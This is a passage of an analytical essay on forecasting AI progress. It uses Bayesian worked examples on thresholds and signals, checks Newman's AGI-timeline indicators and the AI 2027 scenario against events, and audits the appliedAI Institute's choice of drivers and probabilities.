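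If the forecaster uses numbers instead of ratings, Bayes' rule gives the new forecast. The forecaster multiplies the starting probability of each projection by the chance of seeing the signal under that projection, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. The table takes its starting probabilities from the appliedAI Institute's forecast. The signal is a median of at least 2.5 times in METR's next survey, and the chances of seeing it under each projection are invented.

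| | Plateau | Continued pace | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Chance of the signal | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.25% | 30% | 40.5% |
| Forecast if the signal appears | 0.4% | 42% | 57% |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 16% | 68% | 15% |

The signal has a 90% chance of appearing if progress accelerates, but seeing it raises the probability of acceleration only from 45% to 57%. The update is small because the signal also has a 60% chance of appearing if progress continues at its current pace, so it is only 1.5 times as likely under acceleration.

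If the forecaster had set the threshold at 4 times instead, with likelihoods of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.8, the signal would be a little less likely under acceleration than before. But it would be four times as likely under acceleration as under continued pace, and seeing it would raise the chance of acceleration to 78%.

The likelihoods are guesses, so it is worth trying other values. Changing the 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the answer from 78% to 70%, and changing it to 0.1 raises the answer to 88%. The forecaster will usually find it hardest to estimate how often the signal would appear when nothing unusual is happening, and that number has a large effect on the result.

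### Where to put the threshold

Raising a threshold makes a signal stronger evidence when it appears, but also makes it rarer. Suppose METR repeats its Anthropic assessment in late 2027. The forecaster expects it to find that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1 if progress has plateaued, 2 if it has continued at the same pace and 3 if it has accelerated, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in each case. These numbers are invented for illustration.

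| Threshold | Chance of reaching it | Acceleration if reached | Acceleration if not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 84% | 53% | 4% |
| 2.5 times | 46% | 74% | 20% |
| 3.5 times | 11% | 93% | 39% |

The threshold of 2.5 removes about 30% of the variance in the acceleration forecast, and the other two thresholds remove 12–13% each. A good starting point for a threshold is therefore halfway between the two most likely projections.

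Some thresholds are likely to be crossed in every scenario, so they are worth tracking only as a warning of a slowdown if they are missed. For example, AI already writes about 90% of Anthropic's code. Suppose the chance of that share passing 95% by the end of 2027 is 80% in a plateau, 98% at the continued pace and 100% in an acceleration. Crossing the threshold would then raise the probability of acceleration only from 45% to 46%, while failing to cross it would raise the probability of a plateau from 5% to 50%.

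A sharp threshold also exaggerates small differences. With the same invented numbers and a threshold of 2.5, an estimate of 2.4 would count as a failure and cut the probability of acceleration to 20%, while 2.6 would raise it to 74%. Applying Bayes' rule to the estimates themselves gives 42% and 52%. The forecaster should therefore use the threshold to decide when to review the forecast and the actual figure to decide how far to move it.

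Companies can't always do this, because crossing a line may oblige them to act. Cotra explains that Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI to plausibly be the cause. Anthropic said in August that it hadn't reached a factor of 2, but in November Cotra concluded that it had crossed the threshold. Cause is much harder to establish than speed, so a forecaster should avoid putting both in one signal.

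### When nothing happens

If a signal's appearance would raise the forecast, its absence has to lower it. In the survey example with the lower threshold, a median below 2.5 would cut the probability of acceleration from 45% to 15%, a 30-point drop, while the signal's appearance would raise it by 12 points to 57%. The signal has about a 71% chance of appearing, and 71% of 57% plus 29% of 15% is about 45%, the original forecast. Anyone who plans to raise the forecast if the signal appears and leave it unchanged otherwise should already have a higher forecast.

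The AI Futures Project applied this reasoning to the opinions of AI company staff, some of whom expect AI to automate coding by 2029. Their belief is weak evidence, since they may be optimists, but it must count slightly in favour of that forecast, because the project would have seen good reason to doubt it if nobody at the companies had thought it possible. In August 2025, Greenblatt similarly reviewed the forecast for AGI after the very fast progress that had seemed possible that year did not happen.

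Forecasters should update gradually as time passes without a signal appearing, rather than waiting for the deadline. For example, a signal might have a 2%, 20% or 80% chance of appearing within a year under the three projections, and be equally likely to arrive in any month. If it hasn't appeared after three months, the probability of acceleration falls from 45% to 41%. It falls to 35% after six months, 28% after nine and 17% at the deadline. A forecaster who waits until the deadline to update will have published probabilities of acceleration that were too high for most of the year.

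The absence of a signal is evidence against acceleration only if outsiders would have seen the signal had it occurred. A company that is accelerating quickly has more to hide from competitors, so a missing METR assessment in 2027 might be slightly more likely under acceleration. If the forecaster can't tell whether a cancelled assessment makes acceleration more or less likely, it's better to leave the forecast unchanged.

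### Signals that share a cause

Suppose the survey median passes 4 and the Codex share passes 50%, and each result has likelihoods of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying the two sets of likelihoods gives acceleration a 94% chance. But a new coding agent that makes it easy to produce a lot of optional code could raise both figures without speeding up research much.

The update should use the probability of the Codex signal given that the survey signal has already appeared. If that probability is 90% under acceleration and 70% under the other projections, the Codex signal raises the probability of acceleration from 78% to 82%. If both signals came from the same data, the Codex signal would add no information.

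METR published its Anthropic assessment on November 5, 2026. The next day, Cotra wrote that superintelligence might be a year away on a naive extrapolation, and Lorica called the central finding significant. On November 10, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply forward, and Lifland and colleagues named the METR report as the single biggest reason. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects further revisions made in response, along with the views of many sceptics. Most of the evidence behind these reactions came from one assessment of one company, though a forecaster reading the commentary might have thought there were many independent sources. The commentators contributed useful reasoning about that assessment, but no additional measurements.

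### When a benchmark wears out

If a signal's deadline is two years away, the test behind it may stop working first. Greenblatt warned in August 2025 that METR's tasks might not measure time horizons beyond about eight hours, and described longer horizons as what an extended set of similar tasks would show. By May 2026 METR was warning about measurements above 16 hours. Anyone who had set a 40-hour threshold in 2025 would have needed a replacement test before the threshold could be reached.

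When a new test replaces an old one, the forecaster should have results from both for some of the same models. Suppose three models have time horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours on the old tasks, and 3, 6 and 12 hours on the new ones. The new figures are 1.5 times the old, so a threshold of 40 hours becomes 60. If the new figures are 2.4, 6 and 16 hours instead, no single multiplier converts old figures to new ones. From the weakest model to the strongest, the time horizon doubles twice on the old tasks and about 2.7 times on the new ones, so the new series grows faster even though the models are the same. The forecaster should then publish both series for as long as possible and restate the threshold, the likelihoods and the trend together.

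METR revised its time horizon series by adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the original estimate was that time horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year, while the recent rate in the revised series is tenfold. Part of the difference comes from fitting only recent models. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier and listed the switch to the new series among its reasons, so some of that change came from better measurement of past progress rather than from new progress.

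Labelling every revision by its cause keeps readers from mistaking changes in measurement or judgement for new evidence. In the April update, the results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were new evidence, the switch to METR's new series was a change in measurement, and Kokotajlo's lower requirement for Automated Coder was a change in judgement.

### How often to revise

The AI Futures Project tentatively planned quarterly updates. It published one in April 2026, the next in mid-August, late because its staff were busy with other work, and another in November, days after METR's assessment. This suggests that a sensible rule is to revise every quarter, and between those dates only when a signal crosses a threshold set in advance.

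Intermediate checkpoints make the quarterly reviews more useful. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, which implied about 12 hours in August, but METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 reached that level in February. Being five or six months ahead of a checkpoint is a good reason to review the forecast early, though the wide error range on METR's estimate was a good reason not to revise the forecast all the way to match it.

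Forecasters can also test whether they are overreacting. If their probabilities are well judged, the squared changes in a forecast from its start until the answer is known should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. For a 45% chance of acceleration, this is 0.2475, or a typical change of about 8 percentage points in each of 36 monthly revisions. Someone who typically moves by 15 points a month will accumulate more than three times the expected total and is probably reacting to noise. A single forecast can exceed the expected total by chance, so the test works better on several forecasts.

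When a result is improbable under every projection, reweighting the projections isn't enough. If a result had a 0.1% chance under continued pace and 4% under acceleration, Bayes' rule would put acceleration at about 97%, even though the result was also very unlikely under the forecaster's version of acceleration. The AI Futures Project was in roughly this position in November, having given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's figures implied. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model's parameters and structure, but reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong.

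### Steve Newman's list after two years

In January 2025, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman published *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, which lists signs that would distinguish a slow path to AGI from a fast one. On the slow path, AI is about as much a part of daily life in 2035 as smartphones are now, but hasn't drastically changed the world. On the fast path, AI could replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, though probably not before the end of 2028. Newman expected the fast path to bring major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026, so December 2026 is a fair time to check them.

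| Sign of the fast path | By December 2026 | Value as a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning keeps improving and helps beyond maths and code | FrontierMath scores rose from 41% to 94% in nine months; evidence from less clear-cut tasks is mixed | The scores weren't diagnostic, but the second half was |
| AI can do work that doesn't fit into a chat session | Yes in software; none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee | Too vague: "more ability" has no threshold |
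| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and is harder to trick | Depends on the test | Too vague |
| People widely adopt agents that can work for hours | Yes in software; 12-hour time horizon in February | Diagnostic |
| People use AI for longer and longer tasks | Yes, on the Codex data | Diagnostic, but needed a threshold |
| Use spreads beyond early adopters | OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed $100 billion a year | Too vague about who is an early adopter |
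| A larger model brings a broad jump, preferably in 2025 | No clear case in 2025 | Misleading |
| Data-centre spending keeps growing geometrically | Yes: $416 billion in 2025, over $700 billion planned for 2026 | Clear but weak |
| At least one breakthrough a year as big as reasoning models | None that outsiders can identify | Not observable |

The sign about agents worked best because it differed between the two paths. On the slow path, problems that take people more than a few hours prove especially difficult for AI, and commentators are still announcing the "Year of the Agent" well after 2030. On the fast path, agents have mixed results in 2025 and are widely adopted in 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that agents for everyday computer tasks did struggle to attract users in 2025. By February 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, the coding agent Claude Code had annualised revenue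 of more than $2.5 billion, nine months after its release. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that agents are doing valuable work in software and science. If Newman had set a threshold of ten hours by the end of 2026, with a 75% chance of crossing it on the fast path and a 20% chance on the slow one, crossing it would have raised the probability of the fast path from 50% to 79%.

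High scores in mathematics are weaker evidence of which path we are on, because Newman's slow path also includes increasingly impressive results on FrontierMath. The paths differ in whether the gains extend to work without clear right answers, and evidence on this is still thin. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled covers well-specified tasks. Lifland and colleagues mention preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste (the ability to pick promising experiments), but these also came from tasks with checkable answers.

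Spending was easy to score and matched the fast path. However, Newman said only that spending *may* pull back on the slow path. If continued growth had a 95% chance on the fast path and 60% on the slow one, seeing it would raise the probability of the fast path from 50% to just 61%.

The sign about larger models was misleading. Newman wanted a jump like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, preferably by the end of 2025. Greenblatt observed in August that companies had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's without any very large jump. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which was released in February. A forecaster would have counted this against the fast path just as progress at Anthropic was speeding up. The breakthrough sign could also mislead, because a company that finds a better training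 method may not tell anyone.

Newman thought the most important question was probably how much AI was speeding up AI research, but doubted that outsiders would be able to see the answer, so it isn't among the signs. A commenter on the post proposed a test, giving about a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would raise researchers' productivity at a company like OpenAI as much as if they worked ten times as fast. Another commenter expected a doubling at most. In November 2026 Cotra estimated the speedup at Anthropic at perhaps tenfold, and staff there informally reported about twelvefold. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and self-reports tend to run high, so the test isn't settled. Still, it had a number and a date, and the two commenters expected different results. Newman's slow path allows for a doubling of researchers' speed, so the sign "AI is accelerating research", without a number,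 would have fitted both paths.

### Measuring progress against *AI 2027*

A forecaster can also write one complete scenario and measure how quickly real events follow it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project has since compared the scenario's predictions with events. If something predicted for two months after publication happens after four, the pace is 50% of the scenario's.

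In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace of progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's. To turn this into a date, the forecaster divides the time the scenario takes to reach a milestone by the pace. A milestone 20 months into the scenario would take about 27 months at 75% and 33 months at 60%. Counting from April 2025, that gives mid-2027 and early 2028, the same dates Kokotajlo derives for Automated Coder at those speeds. Moving from 90% to 70% would delay this milestone by about six months.

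The calculation assumes that the pace stays constant. In February, when the estimate was 65%, simple division put the scenario's final stretch, from automated coding to superintelligence, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Progress can also be behind the scenario without being behind its creators' forecasts, because they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI when they published it but their median dates were later.

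The overall pace depends heavily on what goes into it. In February the individual metrics ranged widely.

| Metric | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Two different curves | 66% or 104% of the predicted pace |

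The time horizon has two scores because the chart published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was slower than the curve on the chart but slightly faster than a corrected curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo also had to adjust for METR's new tasks before making either comparison.

The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them by category and got 58–66%, depending on the type of average. Treating the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. If all seven had been exactly on schedule, the other eight would have averaged about 53%. The grouped figure is better for tracking capability, because otherwise compute, a single well-documented input, gets nearly half the weight.

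New information about the past can change a score too. The scenario overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, because it was written before METR published its experiment in which AI slowed developers down. When the AI Futures Project lowered that starting figure, its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The measured pace was therefore very low, although AI had become considerably more helpful during the year. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project conceded that this arguably graded the scenario too harshly.

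Outsiders using the same scenario have reached more favourable conclusions. *Checking in on AI-2027* found in autumn 2025 that the August predictions had essentially come true by the end of September, and described reality as about a month behind. But a one-month delay means that five months of predicted progress took six, which is about 83% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, a milestone due after 20 months would be four months late.

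By August, the project had changed what it measured. It dropped old predictions about benchmarks and compute, and separated the effect of public AI models on research from the effect of companies' internal models. The rise from 65% to 70–90% therefore reflects changes in the grading as well as in AI. The least accurate prediction was for public concern about AI, which the project measured with a survey whose results had hardly changed. Lifland and colleagues thought the subject had clearly become more prominent and wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey.

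The metrics moved further apart in November. AI's contribution to the speed of research, which had lagged behind the others in August, was now five months ahead of the scenario, according to Lifland and colleagues. Eleven days later, Naam compared the scenario with the length of real tasks that AI completes at 80% success inside OpenAI and Google, and found that the scenario's figures were 111 and 114 times too high, or nearly seven doublings. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the scenario's time horizons describe benchmark tasks and office work is messier, but it matters to anyone who uses the scenario to plan for automation at work. A forecaster who tracks pace this way should set the metrics and their weights before grading, publish each score next to the average, and recalculate the old average whenever the list of metrics changes.

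## An audit of one published choice of drivers

The appliedAI Institute published enough of its reasoning for other people to check it. *Preparing for the Age of AI* gives the three tests, the topics that failed them, the signals for each driver with a confidence rating, the probabilities, and the events that should change them. The first version dates from March 2026 and uses evidence from February. A web version lists August 6 as the date of its last update and expert review.

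### An outcome without a number

The institute forecasts capability speed but gives it no unit. "Continued pace" means roughly the pace of recent years, which depends on the trend the reader has in mind. The institute cites a time horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a doubling time of about seven months. After three years, the horizon would be about 230 hours at that rate, or about 2,200 hours at the 131-day doubling time that METR measured from 2023 onwards. A horizon of 1,000 hours in 2029 would be an acceleration compared with the first trend and a slowdown compared with the second. The institute puts 95% of its probability on continued pace or acceleration, so this ambiguity affects nearly the whole forecast.

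The three projections also leave a gap, although the appliedAI Institute describes them as collectively exhaustive. Capabilities improve "only marginally" in a plateau and about as fast as before in the next projection up, so progress at half the recent pace fits neither. Hobbs and colleagues avoid this gap by including a fourth class, slowing progress, between stalling and continuing.

The institute's broad definition of the outcome is easier to defend. It counts improvement on all "economically and socially relevant tasks", including physical work. A ministry or a manufacturer has good reason to want that breadth, even though it makes the forecast harder to score than a forecast of a benchmark index.

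### Agentic autonomy

The institute defines this driver as the ability of AI systems to carry out multi-step goals "with acceptable reliability, cost, and oversight requirements". It defines the automation frontier in nearly the same way, as the boundary of the tasks AI can do reliably "with acceptable quality, cost, and oversight". It defines capability speed as the rate at which that boundary expands. If agents become more autonomous, the frontier has moved by definition, so autonomy can't explain why it moved. The institute's definition of AI advancement also lists "agentic execution" as one of the improvements that count.

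The signals have the same problem. Three of the six are scores on SWE-bench (software problems), OSWorld (using a computer) and GAIA (multi-step research tasks), all of which measure what AI can already do.

Autonomous agents could still cause later progress by doing AI research, and the institute lists this as an interaction between drivers. But AI research automation is already on the list, so counting autonomy as well would count the same speed-up twice. If a forecaster holds research automation fixed, greater autonomy has little further effect on the speed of progress, except through the revenue that agents bring in.

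A narrower version, limited to the software around a model, could pass. Developers can improve this software, which gives the model tools, memory and ways to divide up work, without changing the model. In March 2025 Todd also chose four drivers: pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing at the time of use, and this surrounding software, known as agent scaffolding. Developers put all four into a system, so none of them restates the result. Todd argued that they would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. Todd's numbers for them were still too low, so a sound list of drivers doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

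### Robotics

The institute suggests that data from robots at work could improve AI models and that physical automation could speed up hardware development, but neither looks likely to speed up AI progress much by 2029. The institute's best examples are robots that load car parts at BMW and robots that plug in battery connectors at the Chinese manufacturer CATL. Data from such work should mostly help with controlling robots.

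The institute's own figures also suggest that robots will spread too slowly to change the supply of chips or data centres much. It estimates that companies shipped 10,000–15,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. Most run for one to four hours on a battery, and battery life improves by 5–10% a year. Even at 10%, a four-hour battery life would rise to only 5.3 hours after three years, well short of an eight-hour shift.

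Robotics therefore fails the second test if the forecast is about the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or METR's time horizon. Under the institute's broader outcome, better robots do count as progress, but they are part of the outcome rather than a driver of it. A forecaster who cares about physical work would do better to forecast it separately, because batteries and robot hands affect it a lot and affect little else.

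Combining the two can distort the forecast, because the institute weights its drivers "roughly equally", with some extra attention to research automation. A good year for Chinese robot factories could push the forecast towards acceleration about as much as a major new training method would.

### AI research automation and the 90% figure

The institute calls this driver the "swing factor" between progress continuing at its current pace and accelerating. The driver deserves that attention because it is uncertain, it could greatly change the pace of progress, and outsiders can partly observe it. However, the institute's evidence is much weaker than its choice of driver.

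Its main evidence is that AI writes about 90% of Anthropic's code and that the company's engineers have become 67% more productive. From this it concludes that feedback loops are "operational at frontier AI labs". But the same share of AI-written code can accompany either a speed-up or a slowdown.

The institute's scale gives contradictory readings of Anthropic's two figures, though both describe the same engineers using the same tools. In the web version, productivity gains of 50–70% are a sign of continued pace, which fits Anthropic's 67%, but AI writing 90% or more of the code is a sign of acceleration (P3), which fits its 90%. The institute calls the code figures a "strong P3 signal", yet elsewhere on the page describes the feedback loop as "not yet self-sustaining".

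Research includes a lot of work besides coding. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but is harder to apply to choosing a new research direction, where success may take a long time to confirm. A company could automate all its coding and still depend on people to choose research directions.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a much better signal. METR gave every participant the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model, and eight hours of active working time. It randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

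Both groups could have let AI write all their code, and the code share would then have been the same for both. The method also avoids a problem that weakened METR's earlier experiment, because nobody has to work without AI. But it measures the gain from one model to the next, so it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. The test also covers a single task with an easily measured result, and the gain might be smaller in messier research.

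The institute may well have been right that AI was speeding up AI research. METR's November assessment of Anthropic supports that conclusion, but it relies on data on the pace of progress that didn't exist in March.

### Architectures and training paradigms

This driver covers new model designs and new ways of training them. The institute's examples include Nested Learning, a Google design whose parts update at different rates so that a model can keep learning without losing what it already knows. They also include causal AI from the Swiss company INAIT, which is meant to learn causes and effects instead of correlations. Either could matter a great deal or hardly at all, so the driver easily passes the uncertainty test. A new training method changed the pace of progress in 2024.

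This driver's main weakness is that it is hard to observe. The institute follows announcements and research papers, and estimates that publications on alternative designs have increased by about 40% a year. That count misses methods that companies keep secret, and even a large number of papers may contain nothing that works at scale. The driver is important enough to belong on the list, but its signals should move the forecast only a little.

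The institute also makes the driver too hard to contradict. In its acceleration projection, either a new paradigm emerges or existing methods continue "to yield surprising gains". The second possibility requires only that progress be faster than people expected, so almost any acceleration would confirm the driver. A better definition would specify a particular change, such as a new method that reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, on top of the usual yearly gain.

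### Excluded topics that come back

Compute, regulation and security are three of the four topics that the institute excludes. All three come back later as signals or triggers.

The institute treats compute as a baseline condition that affects every projection similarly, but it also lists "compute infrastructure scaling" as a signal under architectures and rates it as evidence that progress will keep its pace or accelerate. A factor can't affect all the projections similarly and also help to choose between them. The institute says this signal tests whether models still improve predictably with more compute, but spending only shows that investors expect them to. Compute and architectures are also hard to separate because, as Epoch AI's *AI 2030* points out, much of the progress in AI research has come from methods that make it possible to use more compute.

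The exclusion is sound for a 12-month forecast but not for the institute's 36-month forecast. Even the figures for the current year are unsettled. The web version puts 2026 investment by the largest American cloud companies at over $600 billion in one place and at $350 billion or more in another.

The institute also excludes regulation from its drivers, yet it lists a "regulatory halt of frontier development" and a major safety incident among the events that would shift its forecast towards a plateau. It includes security incidents as a signal under agentic autonomy.

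A forecaster can consistently assume that governments won't halt AI development and still watch for a halt, because a halt would mean the assumption had failed. The forecaster then needs to label it as a check on an assumption and include the chance of failure in the probabilities. That chance is especially important here because the institute thinks only an outside shock, such as a safety incident, a geopolitical disruption or a shortage of resources, could plausibly lead to a plateau. If so, its probability of a plateau depends almost entirely on topics that its list of drivers leaves out.

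### From four drivers to 5%, 50% and 45%

The institute says it used structured judgement and no formula, which is a reasonable way to combine such different evidence. But the case for a 5% chance of a plateau is inconsistent with simple arithmetic.

The institute argues that a plateau would require all four drivers to stall at once. If the drivers were independent and equally likely to stall, each would need a 47% chance of stalling for the chance of all four stalling to be about 5%. A forecaster who sees "strong progress on all fronts" would not give each driver nearly even odds of stalling. But the institute also writes that in a plateau "constraints in one area limit progress across all", which suggests that one stalled driver might be enough to cause one.

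| Assumption | Chance that each driver stalls | Chance of a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| All four must stall, independently | 47% | 5% |
| All four must stall, independently | 10% | 0.01% |
| One stall is enough, independently | 1.3% | 5% |
| One stall is enough, independently | 10% | 34% |
| A 5% chance of a shock that stalls all four; otherwise as in the second row | 14.5% | 5.01% |

The last row is closest to what the institute seems to believe. In that case the 5% is the chance of a severe shock, and evidence about benchmarks, code and robots hardly affects it. The institute should estimate the chance of each kind of shock. If there were three kinds, each with an independent 3% chance of happening within 36 months and stopping progress, the probability of a plateau would be about 9%.

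A figure of 5% may still be about right. Hobbs and colleagues call stalled progress plausible, but progress since March has been fast. The institute's claim that no major expert predicts stagnation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an expert can expect progress to continue and still give stagnation a 10% chance.

The institute bases its 45% for acceleration partly on the views of the heads of AI companies. For example, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects very powerful AI in 2026 or 2027. The institute doesn't mention the expert panel run by Murphy and colleagues, who found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of such predictions. But according to Todd, anyone who assumed that what company heads promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. If the end of 2027 was about two years away when the institute wrote, allowing up to three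 times as long moves Amodei's latest date to about 2032. The resulting range extends well beyond the 36 months, so it supports a substantial chance of acceleration but not 45% specifically.

The institute also counts some evidence more than once, which can make its case look stronger than it is. It uses SWE-bench scores as a signal for both agentic autonomy and research automation. It uses Anthropic's 90% figure as a reason a plateau is unlikely, a reason acceleration is likely, and an example of drivers reinforcing each other.

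These errors matter little for most of the measures the outlook lists for decision-makers. Of the 33 measures on the web version, 20 are worth taking in every projection. Another eight are for a future with either continued pace or acceleration, so they depend only on the combined 95% probability. Only five, such as emergency plans for severe job losses, depend on the 45%. Someone who uses the same probabilities to decide how fast to expand a company is much more exposed to the errors.

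### What happened to the triggers

The institute lists eight kinds of event that should make it re-estimate its probabilities. Five point to acceleration, two to a plateau, and the effect of the eighth depends on the context.

| Trigger | Points to | Had it happened by the start of December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A new architecture proves better in production | Acceleration | Not clearly |
| SWE-bench, OSWorld and GAIA scores pass 90%; time horizon passes 24 hours | Acceleration | In part |
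| Several companies report mostly AI-written code; AI substantially improves AI | Acceleration | Yes |
| 50,000 humanoid robots deployed; unit cost below $20,000 | Acceleration | Price only, before publication |
| A credible, independently verified announcement of AGI | Acceleration | No |
| A major safety incident or a halt to frontier development | Plateau | No halt |
| Persistent failures that don't improve | Plateau | No |
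| A conflict over chips, or export controls | Depends | Yes, export controls |

The third is the clearest case. By August the appliedAI Institute itself was citing a report that AI writes most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's November assessment probably also satisfies the second half of the trigger, since METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration it found.

The robot price already met the institute's trigger for a re-estimate, as written, when the institute published its outlook. The same document lists a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree at $13,500. The institute may have meant the cost of more capable industrial models, which it puts at $30,000–150,000, but it didn't specify this in the trigger. The web version of the trigger omits the price but keeps the figure of 50,000 robots.

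The time horizon has probably passed 24 hours, but METR's older tasks can't confirm it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on October 6 the highest figure in METR's data was about 17.4 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55.1 hours. Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success in September implies an even longer horizon at 50%. Kinniment and colleagues have since added longer tasks, so the institute needs to restate its threshold for the new series.

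Even a confirmed 24-hour horizon would be poor evidence of acceleration unless the trigger had a deadline. At the institute's own seven-month doubling time, the horizon would grow from 6 hours 34 minutes to 24 hours in about 13 months, so the "acceleration" trigger would be met by about March 2027 even if the pace stayed the same. Reaching 24 hours in mid-2026 would have suggested faster progress, while taking until 2028 would suggest a slowdown.

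Other thresholds count towards two projections. In the original document, SWE-bench scores of "90%+" are part of continued pace, while a score above 90% "would indicate P3 trajectory". When Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified in April, the institute could have counted it either way. In the web version, scores approach 90% under continued pace, which partly fixes the overlap. Both versions still treat 50,000 robots a year as a sign of continued pace in one place and of acceleration in another.

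The export-control trigger has the opposite problem, because it doesn't indicate whether a new control should raise or lower the forecast. The June order against Anthropic's models was one such control. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in November Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its restrictions. If those chips go to American data centres instead, the halt could slow Chinese developers and speed up American ones. The institute would have to decide whose progress it is forecasting before it could use this trigger.

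#### The probabilities didn't move

On November 24, 2026, the web version was still version 1.0 and still showed 5%, 50% and 45%. The best SWE-bench Verified score it listed was still 79.2%, which Mythos Preview had beaten seven months earlier. The institute had promised quarterly reviews and a response within two weeks of any trigger, but METR's assessment was by then 19 days old.

The institute may have been right to leave the numbers unchanged. If companies were almost certain to report mostly AI-written code whether progress continued at the same pace or accelerated, the report shouldn't have changed the forecast much. But in that case the report was a poor choice of trigger, and the institute should have explained why it made no difference.

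Ignoring METR's finding is harder to justify. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure across all developers was 1.4. Anthropic's figure looks like acceleration, but the figure for all developers could be either acceleration or a fast version of continued pace. The institute can't decide between them because it has no number for capability speed.

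The list has five triggers for acceleration and only two for a plateau, which isn't a fault in itself. But none of the triggers has a deadline, so a forecaster would never lower the forecast because an acceleration trigger hadn't occurred. An ordinary slowdown, such as a year in which scores rose half as fast as before, wouldn't meet either plateau trigger. A forecaster who followed the list exactly would therefore mostly have reasons to move towards acceleration.

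### A corrected selection

The first correction is to define the outcome numerically. For instance, the forecast could use average annual growth in the ECI over 36 months, with less than 5 points counting as a plateau, 5–10 as a slowdown, 10–20 as continued pace and more than 20 as acceleration. These ranges are illustrative, but they don't overlap, and anyone could check the result in 2029. That leaves three drivers to consider.

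| Topic | Place in the corrected forecast | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| AI research automation | Driver | Repeated METR assessments and fixed-task experiments |
| Training methods and model designs | Driver, limited to changes that save a stated amount of compute | Independent tests; findings of evaluators inside companies |
| Compute | Baseline for 12 months, driver for 36 | Spending, delays and the share used for research |
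| Agentic autonomy | Outcome measure | METR's time horizon |
| Robotics | Separate forecast of physical work | Robots in paid use and how long they work without help |
| Regulation, conflict and safety incidents | Checks on assumptions, each with its own probability | Named events, such as a halt to large training runs |

The corrected list keeps two of the institute's four drivers, with the most important still at the top. It also keeps the institute's reasons for caring about robots and regulation, but doesn't treat either as a driver of a benchmark index.

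Most of the faults in this audit could occur in any published list of drivers, so they are worth checking for:

- The outcome has no unit, or the projections leave gaps between them.
- A driver's definition overlaps with the definition of the outcome.
- A driver is important to readers but hardly affects the quantity in the forecast.
- A signal would look much the same whether or not the driver had changed.
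- An excluded topic returns as a signal or trigger, and nobody has given it a probability.
- One piece of evidence supports several drivers as if it were several pieces.
- The argument for a probability implies odds for the individual drivers that the forecaster wouldn't accept.
- A threshold has no deadline, counts towards two projections, or lies below a value already reached.
- A trigger occurs, and the forecaster neither changes the forecast nor explains why not.
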